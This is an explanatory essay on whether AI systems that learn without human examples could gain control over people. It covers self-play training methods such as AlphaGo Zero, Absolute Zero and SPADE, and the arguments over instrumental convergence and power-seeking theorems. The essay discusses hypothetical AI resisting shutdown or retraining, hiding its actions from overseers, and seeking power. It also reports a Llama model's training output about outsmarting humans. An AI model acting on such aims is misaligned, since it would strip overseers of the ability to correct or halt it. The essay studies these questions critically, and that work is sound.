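# Could AI systems that learn without human input come to control people, and how far does that depend on human choices?

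## What do "learning without human input" and "controlling people" mean?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from material that people have made. Some now also improve by trial and error, or by working on problems they set themselves, and some act for long stretches with nobody watching. Whether such systems could come to control people is disputed. Researchers usually call this possibility "loss of control". Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others give it a modest chance but worry about how bad it would be. Much of the disagreement is about facts, especially how capable AI will become, but some of it is about words, because "without human input" can mean at least three things and "control" at least two.

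### Models, rewards and agents

Present-day AI systems are built around a model, a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the connections to reduce it, so nobody sets their strengths by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers usually start by collecting and cleaning the data. Training then begins with pre-training, in which they run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage, a language model learns by imitation, mostly by predicting the next piece of a text that a person wrote.

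Reinforcement learning works differently. The model tries something, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to show the model a good answer, though somebody does have to decide what earns the score. In one common version, people judge the model's outputs and the reward follows their preferences. In another, a program checks the answer, which suits mathematics and computer code because a machine can often tell whether a result is correct. (The word "reward" is technical. It does not imply that the model enjoys anything.)

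An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's controls. The connecting software lets the model take a step, process the result and choose the next step. An agent with access to a bank card may buy a train ticket before its user can disagree with the choice, whereas a chatbot can only recommend the train.

### Three ways of leaving people out

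"Without human input" can mean that people give the system no examples to imitate, set it no tasks, or do not supervise it while it runs. Any one of these can be true of a system without the other two.

AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, is the standard case of learning without human examples. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself. DeepMind's engineers still set its task by supplying the rules and defining winning. It could only choose where to put a stone, and its developers decided when it played.

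In Absolute Zero, a training method from 2025, a language model invents its own programming problems instead of being given tasks by humans. It tries to solve them and learns from whether the solutions work when a computer runs them. But the model was already pre-trained on human text, so everything it does still builds on human examples. Researchers also built the training set-up and can stop it.

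Manus, a commercial agent, can search the web, write software and make purchases without needing its user to approve each step. The user still chooses the task, and the agent relies on a general-purpose model that learned from human writing in the usual way.

Removing human examples, human choice of tasks or human supervision has different effects. Human examples pull a system towards behaviour that people would recognise, and without them it may find methods, good or bad, that no person has thought of. When people choose the tasks, they also choose what the system becomes good at. Supervision lets people catch a mistake before it has consequences, so it is the kind of input most closely tied to control. AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human, but it has no power over anyone, whereas an agent that learned everything from human text could do serious damage if its owner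 gave it wide access and left it unsupervised.

Developers commonly combine these elements by pre-training a model on human text, improving it through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and then releasing it as an agent. Every current system still involves people, who write the rules of the game or the program that checks the answers, pay for the chips, and decide what the finished system can access.

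### What it would be to control people

"Control" is the harder term to define. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long discussions of losing control rarely establish what control is. As part of a larger framework, they define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals would not happen anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and someone who wins the lottery without cheating did not control the draw, because they could not reliably win.

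Controlling people means deciding which goals they can set or which they can achieve, and it need not involve giving them orders. A program that rejects a woman's loan application limits what she can achieve. A news feed that filters what she reads may shape what she wants, and she may never notice.

In 2024 the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, divided the possible loss into three forms. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems would acquire a great deal of power and would not care about human flourishing, and asked what would follow for people. (His own guess is that AI will not seek power insatiably.)

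**Domination** is illegitimate power over someone, and power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players without dominating them, because they have agreed to this and benefit from it. He would be dominating them if he used the same authority to make them paint his house. Bales mostly avoids taking a position on what makes power illegitimate, but one test he mentions is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. Some philosophers think that having this ability is enough for domination, even if the holder never uses it. On that view, an AI system that could compel people to work for its ends would dominate them as soon as it gained that ability.

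**Incapacitation** is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives, including the ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and do things they find worthwhile. It can happen without anyone giving orders. If a factory poisons the river where a village fishes, it incapacitates the villagers to some degree, even if its owners want nothing from them. AI systems could incapacitate people in a similar way by taking land, energy or money that people need, or by making the world less suitable for them.

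**Disenfranchisement** is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could lose that influence and still live comfortably, like the residents of a prosperous town who can neither elect their council nor petition it. Of the three forms, this is the one people usually mean when they discuss AI takeover.

Bales uses these distinctions to argue that AI systems gaining power does not necessarily mean people lose it. Power *over* others requires someone to be dominated, but one party can gain the power *to* do things without another losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and influential, and her patients gain abilities too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, which concerns the power to do things. To show that people would lose power,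 the argument needs a further step, such as a limited stock of resources, or a system to which human labour is useful or human interference is a threat.

Even then, force is not the obvious method. Nations often get more from one another by trade than by war, and an AI system that attacked people would invite retaliation, perhaps with other AI systems on the human side. Bales also points out that a system might have to be capable enough to rule people but still have something to gain from their work or to fear from their anger. Control is also more useful to a system with more demanding goals. A stock-trading program that must give one piece of advice within a minute has little use for running civilisation, while a program that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, has more. Bales concludes that AI power could disempower people by several routes, but that the most radical outcomes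 would require extremely strong AI power, and that the case for this remains speculative. That seems a fair reading of a conditional argument, though it leaves open how likely AI systems are to become that powerful.

### Losing control of a machine and being controlled by one

People can lose control of a machine without the machine controlling them, as when a car's brakes fail. A machine can also have power over one person while another person still controls it. If a warehouse uses software to assign shifts, a worker's week may depend entirely on its output, while the manager can change the software or switch it off whenever he likes. The manager then controls the worker through the software.

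Much of the literature on loss of control starts with people losing control of an AI system. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. People can lose that ability without the system gaining control over them. They can also lose control over their own affairs while every AI system obeys its owner, as would happen if a small group used AI to seize power. Chin and colleagues add the case in which people lose control and nothing gains it. For example, courts overwhelmed by fabricated evidence can no longer do their job, although whatever produced the evidence is not running the courts. The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses the term "control inversion" for the outcome people fear most, in which the AI comes to control its controllers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization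 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of many competing conceptions of loss of control.

People could lose control of AI systems in two ways. In *active* loss of control, a system behaves in ways that undermine oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. Someone may have designed it to do this, or the behaviour may emerge unintentionally from training. In *passive* loss of control, people hand important decisions to the system and then stop checking them, because the decisions come too fast, are too complicated to follow, or are usually right. Competition can encourage this, since a company or government that reviews every decision may fall behind one that does not.

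There is some direct evidence of automation bias, the habit of mind behind passive loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. An annotation task is very different from a society that no longer supervises its machines, but the result suggests that appointing a human reviewer is weak evidence that anyone is reviewing. Passive loss of control could also involve an ordinary system that learned entirely from human examples.

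Definitions of "loss of control" differ in how serious the situation must be. In the 2026 survey, the term applies only when one or more AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it excludes lesser mishaps. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, AI far below superhuman level can cause people to lose some degree of control, and this has been possible for a long time. Two people can therefore disagree about whether loss of control is a distant prospect or possible today, and both can be right by their own definitions.

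### From Butler to Good

The worry that machines will control people predates computers. In 1872 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Erewhon*, a novel about a country whose people had destroyed their advanced machines after a scholar convinced them that machines were evolving far faster than living things and would eventually rule people. The machines in the story never take control, but the scholar argued that people were already handing it over by spending their lives tending engines they could no longer live without. Butler was describing what is now called passive loss of control.

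Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed machines taking control in a talk given around 1951 and first published in 1996. He thought that machines able to learn would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In 1950, he had suggested that the way to build an intelligent machine might be to start with something like a child's mind and teach it partly by reward and punishment, an early relative of reinforcement learning.

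By 1960, a program had learned to play draughts better than the man who wrote it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control through feedback), drew two lessons from it. A machine may work so much faster than its operators that their corrections come too late, so they should be sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea that still drives the most alarming forecasts, which is that a machine good enough at design could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good thought that this "explosion" might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent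 Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. Its most famous line calls the first ultraintelligent machine the "last invention" that people need ever make. A Gizmodo piece pointed out that people who quote this line almost always leave out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

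## How do AI systems learn without human examples?

The clearest cases come from board games. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind left out the imitation for its successor, AlphaGo Zero. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported that the new program started from completely random play and became far stronger than the old one in three days. Researchers have since applied similar methods to language models, although those models start from a great deal of human text.

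### Go and chess from random moves

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. These outputs are useless at first because the network's connections have random strengths. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the loop that improves these outputs.

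The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which together take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation plays forward along moves that the network rates highly or that earlier simulations have rarely tried, until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network forecasts the winner from there, and the program averages that forecast into its score for every move that led to the position. After the simulations, it favours the moves it has explored most often. Its choice is usually much better than the network's first guess, just as a chess player who thinks for a minute usually improves on their first idea.

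When the game ends, the rules decide the winner. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its forecast comes closer to the actual result. It does this by reducing the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's forecast. If the network gave 0.2 to a player who won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. A forecast of 0.9 would have made that term 0.01. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match the search's probabilities, π. The last term discourages very strong connections, which helps stop the network from merely memorising the games.

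The better network makes the next search stronger, so the next round of training uses better games. DeepMind used a new version to generate games only if it beat the current best version in more than 55% of their test games.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games, which beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but had started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

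For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate expert moves. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero was learning a different kind of strategy. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It was also slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that is one of the first things human players learn. Leaving out human examples therefore changed what the program learned and in what order, as well as how well it played.

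Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a more general version of the same program. In training, one copy played 44 million games of chess against itself, another played 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess), and a third played 21 million of Go. Against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so its advantage lay in how it chose them.

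The chess training took only nine hours because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the networks. Generating the games on one chip would have taken about five years.

Both programs also depended on having perfect rules. The rules of Go let a computer work out the result of any move without playing it in a real game, and determine who has won. Few human activities are like this. A company cannot try out a merger a million times to find the best version. Silver and colleagues note that their approach applies most directly to games in which both players can see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss.

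### A model that sets its own problems

Computer code can partly replace the rules of a game, because a computer can run a program and record what it does. By 2025 developers were already training language models on problems with checkable answers, but people still had to collect the problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) worried in *Absolute Zero* that good problems would run short, and that a system cleverer than people might learn little from problems set by people. Their Absolute Zero Reasoner is a single language model that sets the problems and solves them.

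Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so an input of 3 gives 7. In a deduction problem, the model gets the program and the 3, and has to predict the 7. In an abduction problem, it gets the program and the 7, and has to find an input that produces it. In an induction problem, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that fits them.

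For deduction and abduction, the training goes like this:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and proposes a different one, made up of a program and an input.
2. A code executor, which is ordinary software for running programs, tries the proposal out. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, the executor records its output.
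3. The model makes several attempts at the problem, which show how hard it is.
4. The executor checks the answers. In an abduction problem, it accepts any input that produces the right output.
5. The training algorithm rewards the model for its work in both roles and adjusts its connections.

For induction, the model takes an existing program and invents new inputs for it. The researchers started the process with one problem, a program that returns its input unchanged. They say the model could have started without it.

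The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, s is 0.25 and the proposer earns a reward of 0.75. With 7 successes it earns 0.125. It earns nothing with 8 successes, because the problem is too easy to teach the solver anything, or with none, because the problem may be impossible. The formula gives the highest rewards for problems that the solver can barely manage, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty. One success in 8 earns 0.875, while a problem that the solver gets right half the time earns only 0.5.

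The researchers tested the trained models on standard mathematics and coding problems written by people. Their main model started as a version of Qwen that already specialised in code. Qwen is a family of freely available models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and this version had 7 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers such as the strengths of its connections. Its average score rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had chosen. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on code.

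Larger models gained more. The improvement was 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. These results are encouraging for scaling the method up, but they cover only three models from one family. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a rival method that used problems chosen by people.

Training the model to set problems also mattered less than the design might suggest. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer unchanged, the average score fell by 1.4 points. The human-made starting point seems to have mattered more. The Qwen model that specialised in code began behind the ordinary version in mathematics but finished slightly ahead, apparently because what it had already learned from code helped it to teach itself.

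During training, the Llama version occasionally produced reasoning that alarmed the researchers. In one case it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. The sentence is weak evidence that the model had any such aim, because Llama had learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which machines that outwit people are a familiar theme. Writing the sentence also gave the model no power to act on it. Whether such training could make a system seek power is a separate question. But the example does show a gap in the method, which bases the reward on the final answer and its format and so does nothing to discourage disturbing reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

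### R-Zero and the systems of 2026

The code executor limits Absolute Zero to problems that a computer can check by running a program. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced later in 2025, does not use one. It starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, the challenger, writes questions, and the other, the solver, answers each question several times. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the challenger most when about half of the solver's answers match it.

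A majority vote is easy to compute, but it measures agreement, not truth. If the solver makes the same arithmetic mistake in seven of eight attempts, it earns a reward for the mistake. The method relies on wrong answers differing from one another while right answers match. That assumption is reasonable in mathematics when the model is already fairly good, but less so when the model shares a common misconception.

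Other researchers have extended the approach to new kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to agents that search for information, with one role writing questions and another looking up the answers. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to models that handle images. Such models usually need at least a few pictures to start from, so *MM-Zero* adds a third role that writes code to draw them. *LongZero* (October 2026) applies the approach to reasoning over long texts.

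Many useful tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no single correct answer that a program can check. For these tasks, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge, which is a model that scores the solver's answers. Training stops helping the solver once the judge can't tell a good answer from a better one, so the judge is trained too. It learns from pairs of answers in which the researchers have a reason to expect one to be better. They expect the solver's answer to beat the challenger's, since only the solver is trained to answer. They also expect an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task to beat one that the solver wrote in a single attempt. Neither is guaranteed, but both give the judge something to learn from that doesn't depend on its own scores.

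On average, J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than rival self-play systems on tests with checkable answers, and 8.0 points higher on tests without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds of training, while its rivals started to get worse after two. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the improving judge. But they built that judge from a ready-made scoring model with 8 billion parameters, so the "zero data" in their subtitle refers to the self-play and not to what the models had learned beforehand.

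In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes whole training environments, which are small simulated worlds with their own rules, scoring and consequences. One example is a word game in which the player has six guesses and gets feedback after each. The model also writes a hint for every environment and attempts it with and without the hint. Its reward as designer is the difference between the two scores, so 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without gives a reward of 0.6. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint does not help, or trivial, because the hint is not needed.

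With a model of 30 billion parameters, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight tests than the best method that used a fixed set of environments. It also did well on tests of using software tools, which are closer to the work agents are used for. Liu and colleagues found that the designer needed both a memory of its earlier environments and documents from a large collection of existing text to draw ideas from. Because of those documents, SPADE still relied on human material, although nobody had to write practice tasks.

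### Does self-play create new abilities?

A higher test score can mean that a model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it has become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried to distinguish these two possibilities for Absolute Zero. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

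This works because repeated attempts reveal abilities that a model rarely shows. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will almost always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If self-play only makes a model more reliable, the original model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

The self-taught versions, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, did better than the original models when given few attempts, but the originals caught up and overtook them when given many. The originals' advantage was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that self-play left the range of problems the models could solve roughly unchanged.

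Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Training strengthens rewarded answers that the model has produced, so it cannot strengthen an answer the model never produces. The argument is sound, but it may matter less in practice, because a language model gives almost any text some probability, however tiny, and small improvements might add up until a very unlikely answer becomes likely. The experiments covered one method and two fairly small models, and Chae and colleagues accept that larger models or other methods may behave differently.

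AlphaGo Zero shows that self-play can take a system far beyond its starting point. It began with no skill and became stronger than any human player. One reason is that its search kept finding better moves than its network would have chosen, and the network learned to copy them. Another is that every game has a winner, so even a game between two unskilled players provides some information about how to win. Absolute Zero has no comparable search, and if it never solves a problem, it has no correct answer to reinforce.

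Loops built on language models can also lose variety. Chae and colleagues found that the models' outputs became less varied as training went on, which makes them less likely to find something new. When they changed the proposer's reward to peak at a 50% success rate, as R-Zero's does, accuracy fell slightly. Liu and colleagues add that a model with no outside source cannot write questions about things it does not know, and tends to amplify its own errors. This is probably why SPADE draws on outside documents and J-Zero starts with an outside judge.

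### The "era of experience"

David Silver, the lead author of both DeepMind game papers, expects learning from experience to spread well beyond games and code. He and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made this case in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to take it beyond existing human knowledge. They think the most capable agents will eventually learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

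Such an agent would keep learning for months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. Its reward would come from measurements of the world, whereas today's systems are often rewarded based on a person's opinion of an answer. A fitness assistant might use its owner's heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor might use exam results. Silver and Sutton also expect these agents to plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

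Feedback would arrive much more slowly under this proposal than it did for the game programs. AlphaZero played nearly five million games of chess an hour, but a person takes weeks to get fitter, and more computing power cannot speed that up. Simulations could help where good ones exist. Somebody also has to choose what to measure, and that choice can be wrong, since more sleep does not always mean better health. Silver and Sutton suggest that feedback from users could correct the choice of reward over time, which would keep people involved even though they no longer supply examples.

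Zhao and colleagues end their paper by welcoming the era of experience and present Absolute Zero as part of it. Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which continues his work on systems that learn for themselves.

### What people still supplied

The table lists what people provided to these systems other than examples to imitate. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero share a column because people provided the same things to both.

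| What people supplied | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | J-Zero | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or task format | Rules of each game | Three kinds of coding problem, and one trivial example | Instructions for writing and answering questions | Instructions for writing and answering tasks | A standard format for environments, and existing documents |
| Simulator or checker | Game simulator | Code executor | Majority vote | Ready-made judge, which then keeps learning | Software that runs the environments the model writes |
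| Reward | Win, draw or loss | Correct answers, and problems that the solver can barely manage | Agreement with the majority, and questions of middling difficulty | The judge's score, and tasks on which the solver scores badly | Success in an environment, and the difference that a hint makes |
| Pretrained model | None | One language model | Two copies of one language model | Language models for both roles, and the judge | One language model |
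| Computing power | 5,064 specialised chips for AlphaZero | Enough to train models of 3 to 14 billion parameters | Enough to train two models | Enough to train two models and a judge | Enough to train models of up to 30 billion parameters |
| Decision to start | DeepMind | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |

The oldest programs in the table, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, come closest to learning without people. Unlike the others, they did not start with a pretrained model, but they could only play board games. The newer systems work on a much wider range of problems, largely because they start with what a language model has learned from human writing.

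### From practising to doing research

In all these cases, the system improves by following a procedure that people designed. The "explosion" that I. J. Good described would require a system to improve that procedure too, which is the work of AI researchers.

SPADE automates a small part of that work. Developers pay people to design training environments, and Liu and colleagues cite reports that major developers have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on this. In SPADE, the model writes the environments and gets better at writing them. But the researchers invented the hint-based reward, chose the starting model, and ran the comparisons that showed which parts of the system mattered. A model that could also do those things would be much closer to what Good had in mind.

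The loop of proposing and solving can repeat indefinitely, as Zhao and colleagues write, but repeating it doesn't guarantee further improvement. On problems like those it had practised, their smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones continued to improve. J-Zero improved for ten rounds, the longest run reported for any of these language systems that count progress in rounds, but this doesn't show whether the gains would last for a hundred. None of the experiments produced a system that designed and trained a better successor on its own.

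However, these models were small by commercial standards, so the results are weak evidence about what the largest developers could achieve. Absolute Zero's gains were greater with larger models. SPADE's lead over its closest rival also grew with model size in the tests that followed training on games. A larger model might therefore keep improving for longer before it needed new ideas from its developers.

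## Would a self-taught system seek power over people?

Power helps with almost any goal, so a system might seek it even if nobody trained it to. This argument is nearly twenty years old, and in 2019 a group of computer scientists proved a version of it for idealised systems. Several philosophers reply that such results are not nearly enough to show that people are in danger. The dispute concerns AI in general, but learning without human examples matters to both sides, because a system that learns this way would miss both the moral ideas and the stories about machines taking over that language models get from human writing.

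### Why different goals might lead to power

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps with something else, as when a commuter buys a train ticket only to get to work. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different aims would share certain instrumental goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence" and developed the idea in 2012 and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The goals he listed are staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

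Take a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It can calculate more of them with more computers, and none at all if somebody turns it off. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a system with the task of proving a famous mathematical conjecture that turns the whole planet into computing equipment, people included. (Words such as "goal" and "want" are shorthand here for what a system's behaviour tends to bring about.)

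Bostrom combined this idea with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If he is right about both, a very capable system might not care about people, and may have reasons to take resources they need or to stop them from interfering.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a system would not necessarily do something just because it would help the system achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A system might also seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe depends on a wide range of systems seeking that much power.

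Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing power has drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. Some people have answered that a superintelligent system would face few drawbacks in acquiring power. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes knowledge of the system's desires that nobody has. His reply works for drawbacks such as lost time, which matter only to an agent that minds them. But a more capable system would fail less often, whatever it wanted, and that makes the attempt more attractive.

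### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to state the argument mathematically. To see how it works, suppose a system can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. Someone who knows nothing about the system's goal might give each end state a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, such as a random number between 0 and 1. Each of the four end states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so continuing is best three times in four. If continuing let the system choose among 99 end states, it would be best 99 times in 100.

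In this calculation, continuing is more often the better choice because it keeps more possibilities open, not because the system fears death. Turner and colleagues present their result as an answer to researchers who think worries about power-seeking come from imagining machines as human.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the system could do, on average, across many possible reward functions (a reward function assigns a reward to every state). In the small case, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. Continuing has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. The general definition is

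POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the system's present state, and V* is the total reward it would collect from there by acting perfectly. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the definition subtracts because the system can no longer affect it. E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front converts the total to the scale of a single reward. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters, so the number of options further ahead makes no difference. The tendency to keep options open therefore applies to systems that plan ahead.

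When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards among the states, so the theorem does not require rewards to be drawn at random. Suppose the rewards are 9 for shutdown and 5, 3 and 1 for the other end states. A system with these rewards will shut down. But there are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four states, and shutdown gets the 9 in only six of them. Continuing is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that such counts never favour the side with fewer options, provided that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one under different labels.

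The proof also assumes that the system acts perfectly, that the world has a finite number of states, and that choosing one side closes off the other. No trained system acts perfectly outside very simple settings. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this gap and expected later work to extend the theory to the behaviour that systems learn.

Even in the idealised setting, the action that brings more power is not always the best one. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner gives a case in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is the best choice only one time in three.

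### Do the counts predict behaviour?

A system with a reward of 9 for shutting down will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of its rewards would have made it continue. Thorstad thinks this undermines using the theorem as a forecast. He compares it with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would make him a robber, but that does not mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit any.

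Developers choose rewards and training environments with a purpose, so the reward functions that systems end up with are very unrepresentative of the possible ones. The better training has shaped a system's goal, the less convincing the counting argument is.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the theorem's method of counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the system does things like count sheep. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem's method it would be the best choice under most reward functions. In the small case above, splitting shutdown into 97 harmless end states would make some form of shutdown the best choice 97 times in 100. But a sensible system would surely treat all 97 states as much the same, so the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.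 If it were, adding harmless states would be an easy fix for the danger. Any forecast therefore depends on which differences between outcomes affect a particular system's choices.

He also points out that "power" in the theorem includes the ability to do good, so a system that wants to save the whales would seek it too. Turner and colleagues conjecture that planning far ahead would lead systems to gather resources at the expense of others, but they offer little argument for this.

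Researchers have since tried to prove theorems that are closer to real training. In 2023, for example, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that power-seeking can be probable for trained agents. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad responds that these results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and do not establish that systems would seek power itself. That is a fair limit on the theorems, but avoiding shutdown would still be serious, because people who cannot switch a system off have lost control of it, even if it never gains power over them.

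Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, drawing her desires at random, and asking which choices they would make rational. In a single choice between two actions, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Over a series of choices, he finds that Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her current desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

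To see the last tendency, suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one per day, and each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. Each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a four in five chance that she waits on the first day. The shutdown case uses the same arithmetic, and Gallow and Turner agree on this point.

But preferring more choices doesn't always mean preferring survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so if she picks a plan and sticks to it, she will probably play. A world without people might also offer her fewer choices, because other agents keep creating new decisions.

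Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If a system has a thousand possible plans, a bias that doubles the chance of one of them may raise it only from 0.1% to 0.2%. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible of the goals on Bostrom's list. It matters for oversight because a system with this goal may resist people who try to retrain it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes even this goal, arguing that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has. This argument may settle what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring about what a trained system would do, since training could produce a system that protects its goals whether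 or not reason requires it.

### When would a system accept being switched off?

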